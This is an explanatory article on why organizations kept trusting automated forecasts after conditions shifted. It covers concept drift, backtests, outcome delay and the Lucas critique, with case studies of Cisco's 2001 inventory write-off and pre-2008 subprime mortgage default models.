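# How organizations kept trusting automated forecasts after conditions changed

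## How automated forecasts turn into commitments

An automated forecast is an estimate of a future quantity that software computes from past data, such as next month's sales, the chance that a borrower will default, or the sale price of a house. Organizations rely on these forecasts because they have to act before they know the outcome. A factory needs parts before its customers order, and a lender hands over money years before it learns who will repay. Relying on forecasts works as long as the future resembles the past data. Four groups of cases show what can happen when it no longer does: the 2001 inventory write-off at Cisco, a maker of network equipment; the mortgage credit models of 2008; the demand forecasts of the pandemic; and Zillow Offers, the house-buying business of an American property website.

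### From data to outcome

All of these cases follow the same steps. A model turns past data into a forecast, and a decision rule turns the forecast into an action. The rule might be to order enough stock to cover expected sales plus a margin, to approve a loan if the predicted chance of default is under 3%, or to offer the expected resale price less costs. The action is a commitment if it is hard to undo, like signing a purchase contract or paying out a loan. The outcome, which shows whether the forecast was right, comes only after that.

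Petropoulos and Sanders (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, say that every decision rests on a forecast, whether formal or a hunch. They also distinguish a forecast, an objective view of what is likely, from a target, which is what the organization wants to happen. The two are easy to confuse because both end up as numbers in a plan.

The rule that turns a forecast into an order matters as much as the forecasting model. Babai and Prak, in the inventory chapter of *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, reduce stock management to where to hold a product, when to reorder it and how much to order. A sales forecast alone settles none of these, because the answers also depend on the cost of running out, the cost of holding goods, and the lead time between placing an order and receiving it. Two firms with identical forecasts can therefore run very different risks if one orders weekly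 with a right to cancel and the other commits to a year's supply. When a loss follows, it is hard to tell from the accounts whether a bad forecast or a reckless ordering rule caused it.

People can step in at every point before the commitment. They can remove odd weeks from the data, raise or lower the forecast, change the margin in the rule, or refuse to sign. A human change to a model's output before anyone acts on it is called an override (some firms say "overlay"). The case for overrides is that people often have information that the data lack. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the travel company Trip.com, where an AI agent did the planner's job of revising a forecast and logged each change with its evidence. The forecast was for daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route across the Spring Festival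 of February 2026. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, carried the pre-holiday level through the holiday and missed by 263% on average. Prophet, a model that includes holiday effects, missed by 156%, and the revised forecast missed by 33%. This example covers one route and one holiday, and the agent based the size of its correction on the previous year's festival, a method that isn't available when conditions have never occurred before.

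Overriding a forecast can introduce new errors. Petropoulos and Sanders report that people commonly adjust formal forecasts, usually upward, and often make them worse.

### Regime change and two kinds of drift

A regime change is a lasting shift in the conditions that produced a model's past data, so that old patterns stop predicting new outcomes. Seasonal changes are not regime changes. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word "drift" for changes that nobody could foresee, and treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the pattern. Nobody can tell on the day of a shift whether it will last, and the first weeks of a new regime look like a temporary run of poor forecasts under the old one. Cases from the old and new conditions may also be mixed together for a while.

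Suppose a pizzeria predicts its delivery times from distance. A housing estate opens on the edge of town, and the share of long trips goes up, but a five-kilometre trip still takes as long as before. This is input drift, in which the model's inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose instead that the town permanently closes its only bridge. The customers and their addresses are the same as before, but a five-kilometre trip takes twice as long. This is relationship drift, in which the same inputs lead to different results.

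In symbols, with X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, input drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases, and relationship drift is a change in P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the case. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "virtual drift" and "data drift" as names for input drift, and "real drift" and "concept drift" as names for relationship drift. Input drift can be harmless, and it hurts predictions mainly when the new cases are of a kind that was rare in the old data, as long trips may have been for the pizzeria. Relationship drift makes predictions worse even for the most familiar cases.

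### What a backtest can establish

Before an organization lets a model guide its purchases or loans, its analysts usually run a backtest, in which they fit the model to one period of past data and score it on another. The score is a fair guide to future errors if future cases arise in the same way as the test cases did. When conditions were the same in both periods, a good score shows that the model has captured the regularities of those conditions, but the score would be the same even if they were about to change. Adding more data from the same years makes the estimate of error more precise but doesn't show how the model will perform after a change.

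Many firms lack the data to test across regimes. Petropoulos and Sanders note that the enterprise systems where companies keep their records often limit the available history to three or four years, which is short enough to fall within a single boom.

Pretrained forecasting models are trained on large collections of data and predict new series without further fitting. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight of them on live data in June 2026, when each model had to predict values that did not yet exist, and compared the result with three benchmarks built on fixed historical data. The three benchmarks agreed closely, and all ranked Chronos-2 first. On live data, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 fell to the bottom and Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 rose to the top on a score that grades the whole range of probabilities a model gives. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 still led on root-mean-square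 error, which grades only the central forecast. The trial was short, covering one month of ten data streams. Even so, the agreement among the benchmarks did not protect against the reversal, since all three used only past data.

*TS-Fault* (2026) deliberately altered the structure of its test series and compared 21 models before and after. Three pretrained models were among the more accurate on clean data, with squared errors below 0.7. On the altered data, their average errors exceeded 150, the three worst results. A plausible explanation is that these models rely on typical rhythms and smoothness learned in training and cannot adapt when a series loses them. Injected faults are not market events, so the size of the increase means little for a business. The change in ranking matters more, because a firm that chose its model by accuracy on clean data would have chosen one of the most fragile.

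### Outcome delay

Outcome delay is the time between a forecast and the result that shows whether it was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives everyday examples: a bank confirms fraud after a dispute is resolved, a doctor confirms a diagnosis after lab results arrive, and a loan defaults months after it was approved. A machine learning engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained that "Feedback is always delayed by at least 2 weeks."

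Credit losses take much longer than two weeks to appear. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and needs a year to see which ones fail, it will have made about 12,000 loans after conditions change before it has full results for the first month's. Until then, its newest complete figures describe loans made before the change, and they look fine. Errors build up this way without anyone being careless about the evidence, because the evidence does not exist yet.

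Monitoring a forecast's inputs catches only some changes. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated "blind periods", the waits before outcomes are known, of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset. He introduced artificial changes and tested whether indicators that don't need outcomes could detect them. The indicators caught every change in the inputs, but missed changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes whenever the inputs stayed the same. No indicator that works without outcomes could have caught those. For example, if this year's loan applicants look exactly like last year's, their applications can't show that they have begun to repay differently.

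Organizations never observe some of the outcomes they forecast. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has evidence only about those its own rule accepted. Other outcomes are revised after they are first reported. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, where grid operators publish a provisional figure first and a settled one later. When the researchers corrected the forecasts using errors measured against the provisional figures, accuracy against the settled figures improved in only four zones. Using errors measured against the settled figures improved it in all seven.

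### The Lucas critique

Conditions sometimes change because a policy has changed. People adapt their behaviour to the policies they face, so relationships that analysts estimated under the old policy can fail under the new one. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He directed it at the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies.

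One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to fall when inflation rises. In his account, sellers see the prices of their own goods at once but can only estimate the general price level. An unexpected rise in all prices therefore looks to them partly like stronger demand for their own products, so they produce more. Output departs from its trend in proportion to the gap between actual and expected inflation. As long as expected inflation stays constant, the trade-off looks dependable in the data. But if a government tries to exploit it by keeping inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect the higher rate, the gap closes, and the extra output disappears.

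Lucas granted that the models predicted the near future well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them in light of recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. He thought his critique had "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

An organization that changes its own decision rule is in the same position as Lucas's government. If a lender starts to approve everyone above a certain score because past borrowers with that score repaid, it gives people a reason to obtain the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who alter their financial features to suit a credit model until the model no longer works. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the earlier and more pessimistic view of the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any economic forecast with enough authority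 would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. Three scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that still comes true after people react to it, provided that outcomes respond to predictions without sudden jumps. Their reply is mathematically sound, but a firm could use it only if it knew how people react to its forecasts, and data from before a change of rule may contain little about that.

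### A worked example

An invented case gives a rough idea of how much loss a better model can prevent. A firm sells 100 units a week, and demand drops permanently to 70. Each week the firm orders as many units as it forecasts it will sell in a week. Orders take 12 weeks to arrive, and the firm cannot cancel them.

The firm forecasts by exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest sales figure:

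new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (latest sales − old forecast)

The weight of 0.2 is within the usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3 given in *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*. The error shrinks by a fifth each week, so after k weeks it is 0.8^k of the original 30 units, and the forecast is 70 + 30 × 0.8^k. The forecast is 94 after one week of the new demand, about 80 after five weeks, and about 73 after ten.

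On the day of the drop, twelve weekly orders of 100 units are already on their way. Each arrives in a week when customers buy 70, which leaves 12 × 30 = 360 surplus units. The orders that follow are also too large, because the forecast is still falling. Their excess is 24 units, then 19.2, then 15.4 and so on, which adds up to 24 / 0.2 = 120. The total surplus is 480 units, or nearly seven weeks of sales at the new rate. Three quarters of it comes from orders the firm had committed to before any model could have reacted.

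Other weights change only the smaller part:

| Smoothing weight | Surplus from orders before the drop | Surplus from the lagging forecast | Total | Weeks of new demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 360 | 270 | 630 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 360 | 120 | 480 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 360 | 70 | 430 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 | 360 | 0 | 360 | 5.1 |

A weight of 1.0 makes the forecast equal to last week's sales. This removes the lag, but in a real business, where sales vary from week to week, it would also cause false alarms by treating temporary swings as lasting changes. Kim and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for a standard remedy in economics, which shifts a forecast by its latest errors. The shift removes much of the bias after a change of level but makes the forecast noisier when the level hasn't changed.

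Switching to another type of model also changes only how long forecasts take to adjust. *SynForecast* (2026) added a single jump in level to a copy of each of 300 artificial monthly series and compared three methods on the originals and the copies. AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, was little affected by jumps six or more months old. A neural network given only the last 18 months of data did badly when the jump fell within those months and was almost unaffected by older jumps. A method that repeats last year's values had trouble only with jumps less than a year old.

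The lead time has a larger effect on the surplus. If it were four weeks instead of twelve, the orders in transit would leave 120 surplus units, as many as the lagging forecast does, and the total surplus would be half as large. With a twelve-week lead time, even a manager who recognized the change on the first day and stopped ordering at once would still receive 360 surplus units, and would then need about five weeks to sell them.

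People can also make the result worse than the model would. Suppose the planners assume the drop is temporary, override the forecast and keep ordering 100 units for eight more weeks before following the model. Their override raises the surplus from 480 units to about 620.

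## Cisco's order forecasts and the 2001 inventory write-off

Cisco makes routers and switches, which direct traffic across computer networks, and in 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. In the spring of 2001 it wrote off $2.25 billion of parts and products it no longer expected to sell, an amount equal to about a tenth of that year's sales. Few companies had faster data on their own business, and Cisco's chief executive had told investors that these data let the company anticipate demand.

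### Online orders and the one-day close

*E-Business Innovation at Cisco* (Anderson, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2003) describes Cisco's systems around 2000. Customers placed nearly 90% of their orders on Cisco's website, where software checked that the parts in each order were compatible. This cut the share of faulty orders from 25% to 1%. Each order went immediately to an outside manufacturer and on to the assembly line, and these manufacturers built and shipped nearly 80% of products without Cisco handling them. Through a network that Cisco launched in 1998, they could see its sales projections and warn it of part shortages. Executives could look up current sales figures from anywhere in the world, and accountants could close the company's books within a day.

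Cisco's systems recorded what had already happened. According to DQ India's *Cisco's Comeback*, a reprint of a 2003 BusinessWeek article by Peter Burrows, chief executive John Chambers assured investors that the systems could also forecast demand with "near-scientific precision". But an order is good evidence of a future sale only if most customers who order go on to buy. Perfect records of the orders on Cisco's website did not show whether a customer had also placed the same order with a distributor.

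Cisco launched a sales forecasting portal in March 2001. In its account of the portal, the company acknowledged that it had lacked a single accurate source of information, and that this had weakened internal confidence in the forecast and made planning harder.

### The bullwhip effect

A firm in a supply chain often learns about demand only from its customers' orders. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, use the term "bullwhip effect" for the tendency of these orders to vary more than sales do, with swings that grow at each step away from the final customer. The name comes from Procter & Gamble. A companion article by the same three, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), reports that babies used the company's nappies at a steady rate, while distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely and the company's own orders for materials varied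 even more.

One cause is ordinary forecasting. When a shop has an unusually good week, its manager replaces the goods she sold. She also expects higher sales for the whole of the lead time, so she orders extra to cover them. Lee and colleagues work this out for a shop whose sales follow

D_t = d + ρD_{t−1} + u_t

where D_t is sales in period t, d is a constant, u_t is a random shock, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly one period's sales carry over into the next. Suppose that goods take v periods to arrive and that the shop can return any surplus free of charge. If the shop orders optimally, it follows from their theorem that the variance of its orders, divided by the variance of its sales, is

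1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.8, this ratio rises with lead time, from about 1.6 when goods arrive immediately to 5.0 when they take four periods and 8.2 when they take twelve. The manager in this model makes no mistakes, and her forecasts are as good as the data allow, but her supplier still faces demand that varies far more than the demand she faces.

Batching orders and stocking up during discounts have a similar effect, but shortage matters most for Cisco. If a manufacturer can fill only half of all orders and ships every customer half of what it asked for, every shop that needs ten units has a reason to order twenty. Lee and colleagues prove that when retailers expect such rationing, each will order more than it would if supply were unlimited. They warn manufacturers that these orders carry "little or even negative" information about demand. Their companion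 article gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which rationed a popular laser printer, saw orders surge, and then lost many of them to cancellations when it lifted the limits. The excess stock and capacity cost it millions of dollars.

Customers can also place the same order with several sellers, buy from whichever delivers first and cancel the rest. Buyers of memory chips did this in the 1980s, and the practice was already well known and described in print four years before Cisco's write-off.

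There are more anecdotes about the effect of shortages than measurements of it. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (2019) covers 3,251 products at 73 stores with a single supplier over 1,370 days. Stores hoarded when they expected a shortage, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. The increase is modest, but the stores had only one supplier and so couldn't place duplicate orders elsewhere, as Cisco's customers could with its distributors.

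### An example with duplicate orders

Suppose that 100 customers need one unit each and deliveries are slow. To be safe, 50 of them order from two sellers and 25 order from three. The remaining 25 order once. The manufacturer behind all these sellers receives

25 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 25 × 3 = 200 orders

A forecast that counts every order puts demand at 200 units. Each customer then accepts the first unit to arrive and cancels the rest, so the manufacturer delivers 100 units and receives 100 cancellations. Orders have halved even though customers need as many units as before.

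In ordinary times, 100 orders would have led to 100 sales, but now they would lead to only 50. This change in how orders relate to sales is relationship drift, and recording the orders faster or more accurately would not correct the forecast.

Orders fall further if real demand falls too. Suppose only 70 customers need a unit the following month, and deliveries are quick again, so each orders once. New orders drop from 200 to 70, a fall of 65%, although demand has fallen by only 30%. If the 100 cancellations arrive in the same month, net orders are minus 30.

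Duplicate orders also mislead managers about how patient their customers are. MHL News, a logistics publication, reported on work by Erica Plambeck of Stanford and Mor Armony of New York University, which Plambeck began after reading about Cisco. A manager who sees 100 cancellations out of 200 orders may conclude that half of the customers gave up waiting, when all the cancelled orders were duplicates and no one gave up. The usual remedy for impatient customers is more capacity, so the manager expands just as the orders are about to disappear. In one case they modelled, with one manufacturer and two distributors, capacity ended up 20% above the best level. Plambeck called the model "not very realistic" and said that a market with many distributors would be much harder to estimate.

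### From shortage to write-off

Early in 2000, shortages of memory and optical components began to slow Cisco's production. By October its unfilled orders had reached $3.8 billion, according to *Why Cisco Fell* in strategy+business. Late in the year Cisco was telling customers that delivery would take 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001).

In November 2000 Cisco raised its guidance to investors. Late that year its contract manufacturers warned that parts were piling up in their warehouses and asked permission to order less. Cisco's executives told them to keep ordering, DQ India reports. In December several large customers, including the telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom, cut their spending, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001).

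In the quarter that ended on 27 January 2001, Cisco narrowly missed Wall Street's profit expectations, its first miss in 11 years. On 6 February Chambers lowered his projection of annual revenue growth from 50% to 30%. He then spent two weeks visiting customers around the world, who told him they were slashing their budgets. On 9 March he approved 8,500 job cuts.

On 16 April, Cisco publicly warned that revenue for the current quarter would be about 30% lower than in the previous one and that it would take an inventory charge of about $2.5 billion. It still expected its part of the industry to grow 30% to 50% a year in the long term. In May, Cisco reported quarterly sales of $4.73 billion and a net loss of $2.69 billion, according to eWeek. The final inventory charge was $2.25 billion. Cisco reversed $187 million of it in the next quarter, mainly because it settled its purchase contracts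 with suppliers for less than expected, according to its annual report for fiscal 2001.

### Signals in the January 2001 accounts

Many of the signs of trouble were in Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 27, 2001* (2001), the quarterly report that it filed with the American securities regulator in March. The stock and credit figures had changed a great deal in six months:

| | 29 July 2000 | 27 January 2001 |
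|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $145 million | $941 million |
| Work in process | $472 million | $902 million |
| Finished goods | $496 million | $610 million |
| Total inventory, with demonstration systems | $1,232 million | $2,533 million |
| Inventory financing | $25 million | $645 million |
| Inventory turns | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Days to collect payment | 37 | 47 |

Inventory turns are the number of times a year that a company sells its stock. A fall from 7.8 to 4.6 means goods stayed in stock for about 79 days instead of 47. Raw materials accounted for about three fifths of the increase in inventory, while finished goods rose by only 23%. The buildup was therefore more in parts for products Cisco had not yet built than in products it had failed to sell. The inventory financing was credit to suppliers, so Cisco was also helping to pay for parts that it did not yet record as its own inventory.

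Cisco's sales in the January 2001 quarter were 55% higher than a year earlier but only 3.5% higher than in the previous quarter. Even the 3.5% rise depended on accounting adjustments for items such as deferred revenue and goods sold through distributors. Before those adjustments, sales fell by nearly 4% from the previous quarter, and sales in the Americas fell by 9% (the previous quarter's figures are the six-month totals minus the January quarter). The same comparison a year earlier showed a rise of 9%, so the season does not explain the fall.

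By March, Cisco had also disclosed that its inventory was "higher than our current sales forecasts" because of the economic slowdown, and that it might have to take a charge for obsolete stock. Cisco could close its books in one day, so managers could have had most of the figures in the table before the end of January. But by then the company had already spent or promised much of the money and had little time left to avoid the loss.

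### Software, duplicates and stockpiling

Cisco's systems lacked a reliable way to match orders from the same customer, and its customer records were spread over 19 databases. Some observers blamed faulty software, but nobody has produced evidence of a malfunction. The Register's *Oracle didn't help Cisco see the precipice* linked the failure to a suite of business programs that Cisco shared with Marconi, a British equipment maker that had also missed the downturn. A Dell executive had told the publication that Cisco's sales staff and partners sometimes entered the same order three times without the system detecting it. The reporter conceded that this was hearsay, and Dell had its own reputation in online commerce to promote.

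The evidence for duplicate orders is better. Cisco warned in the January filing that customers facing long waits might place the same orders through several of its sales channels. Ian Bell, a former middle manager, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers placed the same order two or three times to get products on time. Bell left the company in 1999, so if he was describing what he saw there, the practice began before the shortages of 2000. Plambeck argued that Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if managers had recognized the duplicates and adjusted the forecast.

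No one has published a count of the duplicate orders, so we don't know how much of the surplus they caused. They can't explain all of it, because customers were also buying less. Cisco's revenue fell by 30% in one quarter, and cancelling duplicates doesn't reduce revenue, since the customers never received those goods.

Cisco also deliberately stockpiled components with long lead times and signed purchase commitments to guard against shortages, according to its annual report. Viranjit Madan, a former engineer, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had abandoned its policy of buying parts only as it needed them. Mike Moone, a former vice president, traced the change to the turn of the millennium. He said Cisco had expected customers to stop buying while they dealt with the Y2K computer bug, but demand grew and the company overcompensated for the resulting delays.

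This was a choice about the decision rule, separate from the forecast, and up to a point it made sense. In fiscal 2000 Cisco kept about 64 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so losing a sale cost it more than wasting a part. A standard formula for buying under uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues use as their baseline, gives a rough idea of how much stock this would justify. A firm that loses 64 cents on a missed sale and 36 cents on a worthless leftover should buy enough to have a 64% chance of meeting all demand:

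64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64

The calculation ignores customers who leave for good after a delay, and counting them would justify holding more stock. Even so, the policy it supports is moderate and depends on a sound estimate of demand. Cisco applied a generous safety margin to a forecast that duplicate orders had already inflated.

### Optimism and the "100-year flood"

Chambers described the collapse in orders as a 100-year flood. He told financial analysts in April, "We never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude," and told eWeek that no system could protect a company against such a flood. He had some grounds for saying so. Cisco's sales had grown by at least 31% in every year from 1987 to 2000, according to the figures Anderson and colleagues give, so a backtest on the company's own history would have included no bad year.

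Other companies also ended up with too much inventory. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, listed 2001 inventory write-downs of $270 million at the chipmaker Agere and $260 million at Micron, among others. Solectron, one of Cisco's contract manufacturers, was left with $4.7 billion of inventory after telecommunications companies had told it to produce as fast as it could, according to DQ India's *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*. These losses show that the mistake was widespread, but not that it was unavoidable, because the companies were reacting to the same shortages and similarly inflated orders, so their forecasts were likely to fail together.

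Some people doubted the boom at the time. Boasson (2005), in *The Telecommunication Industry*, draws on a CIO Magazine investigation to describe how the chipmaker Xilinx added economic measures such as debt levels to a forecasting method based on Cisco's. Cisco replied that the world economy is too complex for such conclusions. The magazine also blamed sales staff who padded their forecasts to guard against shortages, and executives who had never been through a bad quarter at the company. Suppliers had little reason to argue because they had little stake in Cisco's success.

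The contract manufacturers' warning is the strongest evidence against the flood explanation. The manufacturers could see parts piling up while Cisco's order book still looked full. According to strategy+business, Cisco's stock of raw parts more than quadrupled between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, so a large part of the surplus arrived at about the time of the warning. Some of those parts would have arrived anyway because Cisco had already committed to buying them, but the executives added to the surplus by telling the manufacturers to keep ordering despite the warning.

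Cisco's managers may have had a reason to keep buying parts. Techdirt's *What Went Wrong At Cisco* (2001), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan to use the slowdown to clear the backlog of orders. If the slowdown had been mild and the backlog real, buying parts while competitors hesitated might have won Cisco customers. Managers' pay also encouraged them to take this risk, because it depended on revenue growth, earnings growth and customer satisfaction, according to Anderson and colleagues. A shortage hurts revenue and satisfaction immediately, while surplus parts reduce earnings only when the company writes them down.

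Cisco's order-based forecast was wrong about demand in 2000, and better counting would have improved it. But people at Cisco decided to keep buying after the warning, and a decade of success seems to have influenced that decision more than any output of the software did.

### The accounting motive and the shareholder suit

Managers who already face a bad quarter may write off as much inventory as they can, because any parts they later use or sell will then look like almost pure profit. Cisco had an opportunity to do this, and it encouraged investors to disregard the charge. For fiscal 2001 it published a "pro forma" profit of $3.09 billion, excluding the inventory charge and several other items, alongside an official loss of $1.01 billion.

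The figures in the annual report offer a partial test. By 28 July 2001 Cisco had used up $572 million of the reserve that the charge created, as follows:

| Use of the reserve | Amount | Later counted as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Settling purchase commitments | $329 million | $129 million |
| Scrapping inventory | $105 million | none |
| Selling inventory | $89 million | $9 million |
| Using inventory in production | $49 million | $49 million |

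Only $58 million of the gains came from the parts themselves, less than 3% of the original charge. One would expect a larger figure if Cisco had written off large amounts of useful stock, but three quarters of the reserve was still untouched, so the evidence is incomplete. Cisco maintained that it had calculated the charge under its normal accounting policy and did not expect to use the remaining stock. An accounting motive could explain only the size or timing of the charge, because Cisco had bought the parts months earlier.

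Shareholders sued Cisco in federal court in San Francisco in April 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times, they alleged that Cisco had inflated its revenue by lending money to customers it knew were unlikely to repay, often more than twice the cost of the equipment. They also alleged that ill-advised acquisitions had contributed to securities fraud. A Cisco spokesman called the suit "groundless", and the head of its financing unit said that loans for more than the purchase price were typical in the industry. Cisco settled the litigation in 2006 for $91.75 million without admitting wrongdoing. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true, and the settlement does not establish what managers knew about demand when they placed their orders.

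### Later reforms and the 2010 shortages

After the write-off, Cisco began merging its 19 customer databases into one, partly to prevent double ordering, and required sales staff to check with a support team before entering an order for a new customer. An insider told BusinessWeek that salespeople in Europe were ignoring this rule. Lee and colleagues had recommended other remedies in 1997, such as rationing scarce goods by each customer's past sales instead of its current orders, and limiting how much a buyer can change an order as delivery approaches. Either would reduce the incentive to order too much, whereas a database can only detect some of the duplicates afterwards.

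Cisco also tried to get its departments and partners to plan from the same figure, which the trade publication SupplyChainBrain describes as a "one-number forecast" that everyone could rely on. The publication reports that Cisco had learned to fix its planning process and data before buying new tools. A shared forecast prevents each department from adding its own safety margin, but any error in it reaches everyone at once.

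Cisco wrote in an article for INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, that the 2001 write-off had partly prompted these changes and that statistical analysis had already improved its management of demand. When the article came out in April 2010, the company was short of parts again. Demand had recovered from the recession, but suppliers had cut their workforces during the downturn and could not expand fast enough, a shortfall that better demand forecasts could not make up for. Customers waited longer than normal for several Cisco products that year.

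A shortage is harder to measure than a surplus. Unsold stock, like Cisco's in 2001 or American retailers' in 2022, eventually appears in a company's accounts, but sales lost for lack of stock do not. Unfilled orders are a poor measure of those lost sales, because customers who expect to wait have good reason to order twice. The computer maker Compaq, which kept almost no inventory of its new handheld device, reported 600,000 to 700,000 unfilled orders in 2000, according to strategy+business. The shortage was real, since the devices were selling on eBay for up to $300 above the list price, but a company that builds enough to fill such a backlog risks overproducing, as Cisco did in 2000.

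## Mortgage default models before and during 2008

Cisco found out within months that its customers had stopped buying, but mortgage lenders wait years to find out whether borrowers will default. Before 2008, American lenders, investors and regulators all used mortgage default models that forecast far fewer defaults than occurred. Researchers have since rebuilt several of these models to find out why.

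### From loan application to default probability

A loan-level default model estimates the chance that a particular borrower will stop paying, using facts from the loan file such as the credit score, loan-to-value ratio and documentation. A credit score summarizes how the borrower has handled past debts. The best-known American score, FICO, usually falls between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower chance of a missed payment or worse in the next two years. FICO does not consider income or savings. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's price. A borrower with a ratio of 95% has little of their own money at stake and cannot repay the loan by selling if the price drops by a tenth. Documentation is the proof of income and assets that the lender has collected, which may be full, partial or absent.

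The model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a model of this kind to subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with recent credit problems, made from 1997 to 2000. For borrowers with full documentation, and leaving out terms for the type of loan, their rounded weights give

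z = 0.57 − 0.009 × credit score + 0.231 × interest rate + 0.003 × loan-to-value ratio

probability of default within two years = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A borrower with a score of 620, an interest rate of 9% and a loan-to-value ratio of 80% has a z of about −2.7 and a default probability of about 6%. With a score of 560 and a rate of 10.5%, the probability is about 14%.

Loans with low documentation have their own set of weights, in which a higher loan-to-value ratio is surprisingly associated with slightly fewer defaults. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders may have screened high-ratio applicants more carefully before approving them. If so, the weight on the ratio partly reflected that care, and it would mislead anyone who used it after lenders became less careful.

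Automated underwriting software estimated a loan's risk from the application and credit report, then either recommended approval or passed the file to a person. Lenders adopted credit scores quickly. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) cites a bank analyst's sample in which the share of mortgages without a score fell from more than 29% in 1998 to 6% in 2002. Analysts at the time credited scores with making lending more consistent and loan performance more predictable. But the scores predicted risk over two years, and lenders used them to judge loans that often ran for thirty. Rajan and colleagues cite a 1993 study from Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages, which found that the score's power to predict mortgage defaults was about a quarter lower over three to five years.

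### Loans that lenders sold

In securitization, a lender sells its loans, and investors buy securities that pay out from the borrowers' payments. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues studied whether this growth had changed what a credit score meant. They used about 2.9 million loans for first-time home purchases, drawn from a database that covered over 90% of securitized subprime loans.

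They fitted their model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold an average of about 35% of subprime loans. They then used the same weights to predict defaults on loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold an average of about 70%. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors they reported.

| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
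|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The last row understates the problem because the data ended in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans were two years old. The predicted rate halved between 2001 and 2004, as borrowers' average score rose from 611 to 639 and mortgage interest rates fell. Anyone who trusted the model would have concluded that subprime lending was becoming safer.

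The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. A version of the model that the researchers refitted each year under-predicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with low documentation and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. Loans from 2001 and 2002 showed no such gap between the two groups.

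Their explanation depends on the difference between hard information, which a buyer of the loan can check, and soft information, which the buyer can't. A credit score is hard information, while soft information includes a loan officer's suspicion that an applicant is about to lose his job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Ninety of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other ten, whose jobs are shaky, have a 60% chance. A loan officer interviews everyone and turns the ten away, so 5% of the approved loans fail, and a model fitted to those loans will put the risk at this score at 5%. If the lender then drops the interviews and approves everyone, the default rate becomes

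0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

Defaults among approved borrowers have doubled even though the scores and the pool of applicants have not changed, which is an example of relationship drift.

Selling loans gives the lender a reason to drop the interviews. Buyers can't verify what a loan officer learned, so they pay the same price whether or not an interview took place, and the lender benefits from it only on loans it keeps. If an interview costs $200 and saves an average of $500 in losses on each loan kept, it is worth doing only when the lender expects to keep more than 40% of its loans. Rajan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their theory, investors expect worse loans and pay less for them, but people who kept using weights from the earlier period would have been misled. The researchers present this as an example of the Lucas critique, in which a relationship fails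 because people's incentives have changed.

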